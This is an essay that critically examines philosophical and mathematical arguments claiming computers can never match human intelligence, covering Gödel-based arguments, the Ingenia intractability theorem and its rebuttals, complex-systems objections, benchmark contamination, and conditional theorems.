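If people can recognise Gödel sentences and computers cannot, there should be a test that people pass and computers fail. The obvious one is to ask whether the Gödel sentence of some trusted system is true. Aaronson points out that a programmer can easily make a computer say it believes the system is consistent and answer follow-up questions about why. Penrose and Lucas would say that such answers don't count, because the computer does not understand them. In his lecture, Aaronson describes a parody of this position, a sign-up test that asks whether you believe a Gödel sentence and then whether you are a human or a machine. The test rejects machines that answer the first question correctly, because they supposedly lack the proper means of knowing the answer.

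In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose distinguished his own view, that computers cannot even simulate conscious thought, from Searle's view that they might simulate it without understanding anything. Aaronson thinks Penrose slipped into Searle's view when he dismissed the giant table of answers as not a proper simulation.

In *Between The Motion And The Act* (Maudlin, 1995), the philosopher Tim Maudlin also objected that a person's total output is finite. Penrose replied that, by this reasoning, scientists could learn nothing from observation, since a computer could also print every recorded position of the planets without any theory of gravity.

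The comparison with astronomy is a good one, but astronomers have a tested theory that extends beyond their data, while Penrose admitted that the non-computable physics he needed had yet to be discovered. He also objected that a table of answers would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated. That objection concerns resources, which Gödel's theorem does not address.

Lucas conceded even more, accepting that engineers could build machines to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and that a sufficiently complicated machine might one day develop a mind of its own. He wrote that it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". By his definition, any system that could answer the Gödel question would not be a Turing machine. But a Turing machine could do anything that a program running on an ordinary computer does, however well the program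 answers.

Penrose made one testable prediction. His book includes a dialogue with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". Language models now hold such conversations, including about Gödel's theorem. The theorem never ruled this out, because a program can talk intelligently about mathematics without proving its own consistency.

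## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The argument from Gödel's theorem depends on brains doing something that no program can do. According to a newer argument, some program could do everything a brain does, but no one could find that program by training it on data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

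They argued against the claim that AGI is inevitable and close. They did not dispute that cognition is a form of computation, and they described human-level AI as possible in principle. Journalists described the result less carefully. The Belgian technology magazine Computable wrote that there would never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

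Van Rooij and her co-authors imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. The engineer can collect as many examples as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, such as a chess position with a move or a question with an answer. The situation and the response are both written as strings of zeros and ones.

The formal problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, gives the engineer a number *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program, no longer than *K*, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies this condition with probability at least *δ*(*n*):

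Pr<sub>*s*∼*D*</sub> [ *A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>* ] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

- *s* is a situation drawn at random from *D*, and *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe one.
- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. The vertical bars mean "the number of".
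- |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| is therefore the chance of hitting on a human behaviour by guessing at random.
- *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing.
- *δ*(*n*) is how often the engineer's method must produce such a program.

Both *ε* and *δ* may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

The standard is very low. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 20 of them, random guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and a program that succeeded 2.1% of the time could pass. The engineer also gets error-free data, the use of any training method anyone will ever invent, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy on purpose, because if even this version is intractable, the real one should be at least as hard.

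### The Ingenia theorem

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example is a string of *n* bits with a label, 0 or 1, and the solver knows in advance that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* gives the right label every time.
2. No program of length at most *k*, however slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is *n* raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1.

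If *n* is 10,000 and the power is one half, *m* is 100, and the best short program in the second case beats a coin toss by less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), Hirahara proved that telling this near-chance case from the perfect one is NP-hard under reductions that can make random choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

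1. Suppose that some efficient learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run M on the examples many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce at least one program that clearly beats guessing. If no short program beats guessing, M cannot produce one.
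5. So the test results show which case is true, and M has led to an efficient solution of Perfect-vs-Chance.
6. Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, so M does not exist.

The exact margins matter in the third step. Detecting an advantage of one in 10,000 takes roughly a hundred million tests, which is a large number but grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Detecting an advantage of one in 2<sup>100</sup> would take about 10<sup>60</sup> tests.

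The last step assumes, without proof, that no efficient program can solve NP-complete problems, even if it can make random choices. Most researchers believe this assumption, which is slightly stronger than the claim that P and NP differ. The Ingenia theorem, as its authors call it, is therefore conditional.

They concluded from it that the AI systems companies build in the next few decades will be "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive they look. They argued that engineers could not avoid this by building one ability at a time, because joining the pieces efficiently would solve the intractable problem. They also concluded that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

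### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, replied within two months that the letter *D* changes meaning halfway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues explain the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step of the proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle uses. The journal that had published the original paper published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

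If *D* means human behaviour, the second step fails. M is then a method for learning what people do, and it isn't guaranteed to work on strings and labels unrelated to people. Similarly, a machine that reads handwriting may not be able to break codes, so the difficulty of codebreaking doesn't show that handwriting is hard to read.

The proof works if *D* can be any distribution, and the appendix to the original paper does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". But AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any function from examples, so its name is misleading. The theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn every function. As Guerzhoy points out, researchers have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are not learnable.

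Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as a somewhat unnatural problem with "no special connection to human cognition". The reduction therefore has to supply the connection. Sudoku has no obvious link to 3-SAT either, but mathematicians connected the two by showing how to turn formulas into Sudoku grids. A proof about human behaviour would similarly have to turn every Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle into a question about what people would do, and this one does not.

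### Replacing people with photographs

Guerzhoy also checks whether the same reasoning would prove something false. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled, and the best-known competition based on it uses 1,000 labels. If each photograph is a situation and each label is a behaviour, only one behaviour is right in each situation, so guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time.

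The proof now runs exactly as before. If an efficient method could learn to label photographs better than chance, we could solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running the method on the puzzle and testing the programs it produces. No efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so by this reasoning no efficient method can learn to label photographs. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network whose five best guesses included the right label about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for five random guesses.

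The substitution leaves every step of the proof intact, so the proof cannot have used any fact about people. That flaw remains even though a defender could object that the photographs in ImageNet have a fixed size, and that success at one size can't contradict a theorem about growth. Van Rooij and colleagues also can't rely on this objection, because they apply their theorem to existing AI systems and say that these fail even its low standard. That claim is false wherever anyone can measure it. For example, language models predict the next word of human-written text far better than a random choice from the dictionary would.

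### No free lunch and inductive bias

The "no free lunch" theorems concern the gap between learning any function and learning a particular one. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Exactly two functions fit those answers, one giving 0 for the last string and the other giving 1. If every function is equally likely, any prediction for that string is right half the time. The theorems show more generally that, averaged over every possible function, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other.

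Learning works in practice because the functions people care about are not a random selection from all possible ones, and because learning methods favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This preference is called inductive bias. The convolutional networks that did well on ImageNet apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, which biases them towards rules that classify an object the same way wherever it appears. This bias suits photographs, where a cat in the corner is still a cat, but not arbitrary patterns of dots.

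Human behaviour is also highly structured. A distribution of chess moves, for example, must follow the rules of chess, which excludes nearly all the distributions that the Ingenia theorem covers. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive bias for learning human behaviour in general, but points out that no one has proved this mathematically. Whether induction succeeds depends on what the world is like, so an argument that it must fail needs evidence about the world.

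### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy leaves open whether a similar proof could work, but he identifies several obstacles. The most basic is that nobody can prove a reduction to human behaviour without defining that behaviour mathematically. He suggests that researchers might be able to check such a reduction by experiment, but then the result would not be a theorem.

Someone might try to avoid this by finding a part of human behaviour already known to be unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms are very hard to work out from their output. For example, a person using a one-time pad encrypts a message by adding a secret random digit to each of its digits and writing only the last digit of the sum. If the message has a 7 and the pad has a 5, the sum is 12 and the person writes 2. No program that hasn't seen the pad can learn to predict what this person will write.

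No other person could predict it either, so failing to predict it would not make a program less than human. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour that is interesting in its own right. Finding one is hard because people have small working memories and usually need pen and paper for a complicated algorithm. Learning the algorithm may be much easier if the training data includes their notes. The data might also include a computer program for it, since people have probably written code for most of the complicated procedures they carry out.

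A repaired proof would also have to show that no inductive bias, including any that evolution gave people, makes human behaviour learnable. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is achievable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has shown it to be inevitable, and their criticism of the AI companies on that point is valid even without the theorem.

### Later versions of the claim

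Two of the original authors, van Rooij and Guest, have continued to use the result. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind. They present the intractability of AGI as already shown, and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. Their preprint does not cite Guerzhoy.

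Even without the problem with *D*, the theorem would not support the comparison with the sun because, like other theorems about growth rates, it gives no figure for situations as complex as those people face.

The wording became more cautious. According to the preprint, AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, though a footnote allows that they may predict human performance on well-defined tasks. According to the version published in a psychology journal in 2026, they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable "domain-general" way, meaning across the whole range of subjects people can think about. This narrower claim is easier to reconcile with what AI systems do, but the theorem doesn't establish it either. The definition of AI-by-Learning doesn't refer to a range of subjects, so a claim about domain-general behaviour would need a different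 proof.

Van Rooij and Guest have another argument that does not depend on the theorem. People used tables to predict the tides long before anyone knew that the moon causes them, and a program could likewise predict what people do without explaining how they do it. That is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but not a reason to think the program's predictions must be poor.

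### Programs that exist but are hard to find

The most plausible idea behind the Ingenia theorem is Gil Kalai's suggestion that a program which passes for human might exist but be infeasible to find. The blog post *The subset parity learning problem* describes a simple case where one kind of training provably fails to find a small program.

Imagine a lamp controlled by a row of 100 switches. Only some of the switches work, and the lamp is on when an odd number of the working switches are up. A learner isn't told which switches work. It sees random settings of all 100, along with whether the lamp was on for each setting, and has to predict whether the lamp will be on for new settings.

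A small neural network can compute the right rule. But networks are usually trained by adjusting their weights little by little in whatever direction reduces the average error, and here the error gives almost no guidance. A guess that is wrong about a single switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, just like a guess that is wrong about all of them, so the learner can't tell when it is close to the right set of switches among the 2<sup>100</sup> possible ones. The post sketches a proof that, as the number of switches grows, the chance of such training reaching even 51% accuracy in polynomial time becomes exponentially small. Unlike the Ingenia theorem, this result needs no unproved assumption.

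A student with some algebra can solve the same problem quickly. With three switches, suppose the lamp is off when only switch 2 is up, on when 1 and 2 are up, and on when 2 and 3 are up. The first observation shows that switch 2 doesn't matter, so the other two show that switches 1 and 3 do. The same elimination works for 100 switches with about 200 random observations. The problem would be easier still if the data recorded a running tally along the row, because each switch that mattered would change the tally. Guerzhoy expects that including people's written notes would have this effect.

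The example also reveals something odd about the Ingenia theorem. In the cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, the labels follow a rule of just this kind, and Hirahara remarks that finding a rule that fits is easy by elimination. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. A plain list of which positions matter takes only *n* bits, so the hard cases must set the length limit, *K*, below roughly the length of one situation. An engineer with slightly more memory than that could solve them. Real language models have billions of weights, so their developers do not work under such a limit. (If standard cryptography is secure, some other functions are unlearnable even with no such limit, so the general conclusion that some functions cannot be learned survives.)

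No theorem can show that human behaviour itself is unlearnable by every method. The parity result holds only because the set of switches is secret and random. For any one set, a network that starts with the right weights succeeds at once. Human behaviour is likewise a single target, and van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program for it exists. They also let their engineer use any method, including one that ignores the data and prints that program. No single yes-or-no question is uncomputable for the same reason, since some program simply prints the right answer.

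The real obstacle is that nobody knows which method prints the right program. Human researchers face that obstacle when they search for a method, whereas complexity theory measures how much computation it takes to run methods on families of problems. One could define a family, such as the behaviour of every person who might ever have lived, and ask whether one method can learn them all, but that would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Kalai's suggestion remains a reasonable conjecture about how hard the search will be, though training has succeeded at many tasks that people once thought computers could not do, which is evidence against the conjecture's strongest forms.

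### The argument from evolution

At least one search for human-level intelligence has succeeded, because evolution produced people. Guerzhoy uses this in his 2026 classification of sceptical arguments to put pressure on anyone who claims that producing human-level language is intractable. His argument has three steps:

1. The Earth is a physical system, and a physical process on it produced organisms with human-level language.
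2. Suppose that, if P and NP differ, no physical process can produce such organisms with feasible resources.
3. Then either P equals NP, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.

He thinks it is much better to doubt P ≠ NP, since some experts already do, than to believe in an exponentially unlikely event. So a sceptic who simply assumes that P and NP differ may be begging the question.

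The argument leaves out the most natural response, which is to reject the second step. P ≠ NP would not imply that any particular case of an NP-complete problem is hard, or that producing a brain is one of the hard cases. For example, predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids will fold is NP-hard in simplified models, but real proteins fold quickly because evolution kept the ones that fold reliably. The essay *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* calls this "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Machine learning may be finding similarly tractable cases. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says AI already delivers most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, with no sign that P equals NP.

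The history of life is therefore weak evidence about P versus NP, but it does count against claims that producing a brain must take a blind search. If 10<sup>45</sup> organisms, probably more than have ever lived, each tried one possibility, they could cover every pattern of about 149 bits. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. Evolution must have had a great deal of guidance from partial successes, or an enormous number of genomes that would work, or both, while the example of the switches and the lamp has neither.

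It is harder to rule out that human intelligence evolved by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so their existence doesn't show that this was likely, just as one lottery winner doesn't show that tickets usually win. Guerzhoy acknowledges this possibility, but other animals provide some evidence against it. Octopuses and crows solve novel problems with brains that evolved largely independently of primate brains, and human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever. But full human language seems to have evolved only once.

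Even if luck played no great part, evolution's success shows that a search can produce human intelligence but doesn't show that such a search is practical. Evolution had a whole planet and about four billion years, and simulating all of that in detail is far beyond any computer. It also tested organisms by whether they survived, whereas the engineer in the Ingenia theorem learns from recorded behaviour.

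A child's situation is closer to the engineer's. A child observes what people do and within about twenty years behaves like one of them, after hearing far fewer words than a language model reads. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's learning is computation too, and it runs on a brain that uses about 20 watts. Children also act on the world and see the results, which gives them better data than a list of examples. But they start with an inductive bias that evolved over a very long time, and no one knows how much of it engineers would need to reproduce.

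## The argument that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also argue that nobody will ever obtain a program that matches the human mind, but they base this on the physics of complex systems. In an early version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) reasoned that AGI would need to implement a mathematical model of human dialogue, and that no such model is possible. They widened the argument in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and restated it in October 2026. They claim that AGI is "mathematically impossible".

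### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features of complex systems that they describe in their book:

- **Change.** The system gains and loses parts, and even whole kinds of part, as living things do when they evolve.
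- **Varied interactions.** Different parts play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, and the roles can change.
- **Force overlay.** Several of the basic physical forces act at once.
- **Non-ergodicity.** Averages over many possible states do not reveal what the system will do.
- **Drivenness.** Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, as food does for an animal.
- **Context dependence.** The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
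- **Chaos.** Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Living things have all seven properties. Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Because mathematicians can model complex systems only partly and approximately, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

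### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one die rolled 6,000 times averages about 3.5, and so do 6,000 dice rolled once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. Suppose four people start with £100 each, play two rounds, and each get a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses. The one who wins twice has £225, the two who win once have £90 each, and the one who loses twice has £36. Their average is £110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four have lost money.

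Over many rounds, almost every player wins about half the time. A win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,150, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. About 86% of players end up with less than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average.

Although the gamble is non-ergodic, it is easy to model, and the model can be used to find a profitable strategy. A player who risks only a quarter of her money each round multiplies her total by 1.125 or 0.9, and in the long run her money grows by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. But then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

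Their argument requires the future to differ from the past in ways no program could learn. They treat this as a consequence of non-ergodicity, but either can occur without the other. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its rules never change. The seasons repeat every year and have stable long-run averages, yet a program trained only on data from January would encounter unfamiliar conditions in July.

### Simon's two reconstructions

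Simon finds two arguments in the book. Both refer to an "adequate and synoptic" model, which means roughly one whose predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. Both conclude that brains are not computers, meaning that computation does not explain human intelligence. He calls the first the coping argument:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. People cope.
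3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. So brains are not computers.

The second is the emulation argument:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. Brains are among those systems.
3. Without an adequate model, nobody can emulate a brain on a computer faithfully enough.
4. If nobody can do that, brains are not computers.
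5. So brains are not computers.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument, although he points out that approximations often work well. The equations for several bodies attracting one another usually have no exact solution, yet NASA hit an asteroid seven million miles away and changed its course. But even NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead.

He objects that "cope" has two meanings in the coping argument. If it means managing as well as someone with adequate models would, people do not cope. They can't tell whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If coping means muddling through like this, the third premise has no support, because a computer might muddle through too.

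The emulation argument fails to distinguish copying one particular brain from producing something of the same general kind. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a simulated hurricane can still behave as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, a program could be as intelligent as a person without making the same choices as any actual person. Simon compares this to a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the fine timing of human drummers but that musicians still used to make music.

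Landgrebe and Smith have replied that the coping argument is not theirs, and they agree that it has the flaw Simon found. In their 2026 paper the reasoning is closer to this:

1. A computer can do only what some mathematical model describes.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

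This argument works only if "model" means the same thing in the first and third premises. If a model is a set of equations that predicts how a system behaves, the first premise is false, because AlphaGo's programmers had no equations for how a strong go player thinks. If a model is any program that performs the task, the first premise is true, but the third premise is then that nobody can obtain a program with human-level intelligence, which is the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models of a complex system, so they seem to use the broader meaning.

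### A brain's equations and starting state

The argument that a computer could simulate a brain relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis. Landgrebe and Smith object mainly that nobody could obtain the necessary equations and measurements. They say these would have to cover the brain's surroundings too, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

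The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle. But it is about what people can measure, so it doesn't make AGI *mathematically* impossible, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves write of "in-practice unobtainability". A working brain can also come into existence without anyone knowing the positions of its particles or writing down its equations, as happens when parents have a child, though this doesn't show that engineers could produce one that way.

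The argument's other point, that computers can't predict an open environment, applies equally to people. An exact simulation of a person, with a suitable body and senses, would respond to unexpected events as well as that person would, which is all that matching people requires.

### Acting without a full model

Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, even though nobody can model those processes mathematically. If brains manage without a full model of their surroundings, it is not obvious why machines should need one.

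The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour needs no internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is wrong under certain conditions. They consider an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals. An outsider can offer the agent choices between two goals, observe which it pursues, and work out the probability that its behaviour implies for each outcome, much as someone's bets on a race reveal which horses they think will win.

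The better the agent performs, the more accurate these implied probabilities must be. Suppose it achieves its goals at least half as often as the best possible agent would, and one of its actions has a 50% chance of a particular result. If the agent can handle goals of nine steps, its implied estimate of that chance must be within about 35 percentage points of the truth, and if it can handle goals of 201 steps, within about 7 points.

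So a machine with very general abilities needs a model of the world, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but the model only has to be as accurate as the machine's performance requires. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent can remain ignorant of some rare events. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so a person who met its conditions would need such a model too. It assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that the real world has fixed rules.

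A partial model can be enough if the machine keeps checking it against the world. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage from the book saying that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of a forecast that nobody updates. If its errors double every day, they are 1,024 times as large after ten days. But if fresh observations bring the error back to its original size each morning, it never more than doubles. Drivers stay on the road in the same way, by watching where the car is going and adjusting the steering.

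Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, wrote that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. Rapaport asks why a partial emulation would not be enough. People vary greatly in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall within the human range. The book says that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", but human drivers have never had to provide such a proof.

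Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect emulation. They say nobody knows how to emulate, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that immediately masters a new situation while foraging. But they also write in their book that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI replacing people in complex real-world tasks. People perform those tasks with inexact predictions every day.

### "Not with current mathematics"

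Rapaport's other main objection is that the book switches between two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody yet knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but much of their evidence supports only the first. They write that complex systems do not suit "any known type of mathematical model", and that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". Kolmogorov knew of no faster way to multiply either, but a student found one within a week.

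They expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of model, but say that an adequate one would require an advance even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They also say that leaders in the field have ruled this out, citing the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. Rapaport replies that neither man's opinion shows that nobody will ever succeed, since few people before Newton and Leibniz could have imagined calculus.

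Landgrebe and Smith give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which well-established physical laws rule out whatever its design. They say that thermodynamics sets a similar limit on modelling, but no law of thermodynamics specifies how well a program can respond to a complex system. Rapaport compares their argument to claiming that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, a claim that overlooks rockets.

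### Learning when conditions change

The most mathematical part of the 2026 paper concerns machine learning. Training reduces a program's errors on a sample of data. Standard theorems guarantee that the program will do about as well on new data if those data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, so a program's good results in training give "no guarantee as to future performance".

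The argument is right that the usual guarantee does not apply, but a program may still work without it. People have no such guarantee either. No theorem ensures that someone who learned to drive in Lisbon will cope with ice in Oslo, but she can slow down and learn.

Some guarantees hold even when conditions change. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) studied learners that train on cases with the right answers and must then answer new cases. He did not assume that the new cases resemble the old ones or that the process producing them is ergodic. He found a method that keeps adjusting to new cases as they arrive, without being told the right answers. It makes the long-run error as small as desired whenever any method of this kind could do so. He also proved that no method that stops adjusting after training can match this.

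The theorem does not establish how much data the learner needs, and it assumes that the rule connecting cases to answers stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour follows any stable rule. Sometimes, however, a rule seems to change only because the description of the case leaves something out. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over the years, but it stays the same once the question specifies a date, such as 1 May 1990. A program that uses the date and recent events can follow many such changes, though nobody has shown that it could follow all of them.

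Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process is learnable in his sense. So Landgrebe and Smith could not show that human behaviour is unlearnable in that sense just by collecting examples of it.

### What the benchmark audits found

People who expect AGI often point to rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many benchmarks are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, on which the leading models were scoring about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it.

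OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so the models must have seen these during training.

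The two faults affect scores in opposite directions. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. One required a specific function name that the problem did not give. Seeing the answers in advance makes models look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the tests required but the problem did not state. The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems the engineers reviewed, and comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set.

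Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination. Leading models scored only about 23% on it when it appeared, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap exists partly because the new problems are longer and harder. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The initial score therefore did not show a lasting limit, though the broken tasks make the later score an imperfect measure of ability.

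Tests outside programming have problems too. Landgrebe and Smith report that when researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice tests, some commercial models could guess what they were, which suggests the models had seen the questions before. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

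They say that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but do not show that it is impossible. They add that models still achieve measurable but more modest results on tests designed to resist contamination.

### Evidence that does not depend on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith predict that better tests will show that machines cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training data. The proofs of open conjectures that AI systems found in autumn 2026 count against this. No one had proved the local smoothing conjecture before, so the text of the proof could not have been in the training data, and Lean checked the proof.

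Defenders of this argument could reasonably reply that mathematics has fixed rules, so success at it doesn't show that a machine can handle the open-ended situations people face. Epoch AI's study of real work gives this reply some support, since no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Conversation, the subject of their original argument, is less rule-bound. Their book says that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond suitably throughout any given conversation. Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably already responded suitably, though without understanding what it wrote. GPT-4.5 has since passed for human in short typed chats. Possible conversations far outnumber those in any training set, but a program that has learned general patterns doesn't need an example of each one, just as a child can add two numbers she has never seen together.

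Driverless taxis also operate in the kind of environment that Landgrebe and Smith describe. Nobody has a complete model of city traffic, with its weather, roadworks and pedestrians, yet the taxis carry paying passengers through it. But driving is only one ability, and AGI would need to match people across the full range. Landgrebe and Smith name two others they think no machine will ever have: looking after young children in a playground, and answering a heckler with a witty reply. Both are specific enough to test, and nobody has proved that either requires more than a partial model.

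## Why a chain of "ifs" gives weak support

The arguments from Gödel's theorem, learning theory and complex systems all have the form "if certain premises are true, computers can never match the brain." An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. "Every bird can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. If we replace penguins with ducks, the argument is still valid and the first premise is still false, but the conclusion is true. So a valid argument of the form "if A, then C" gives us reason to believe C only to the extent that we have reason to believe A.

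### Conditional theorems and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians often prove conditional theorems, which have the form "if A, then C", where A is still unproved. These are useful because a proof of A would immediately establish C. The best-known example of such an A is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any given point, and the hypothesis implies that the true count is always close to this estimate. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that began "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", according to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

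In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the logarithmic integral's estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is wrong by less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π for any *x* from 2,657 upwards, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are about 4.4 × 10<sup>97</sup> primes below 10<sup>100</sup>, and the error would be below 10<sup>51</sup>, so roughly the first 46 digits of the estimate would be right.

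On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. Schoenfeld's theorem, which assumes the hypothesis, thus became unconditional without any change to its own proof.

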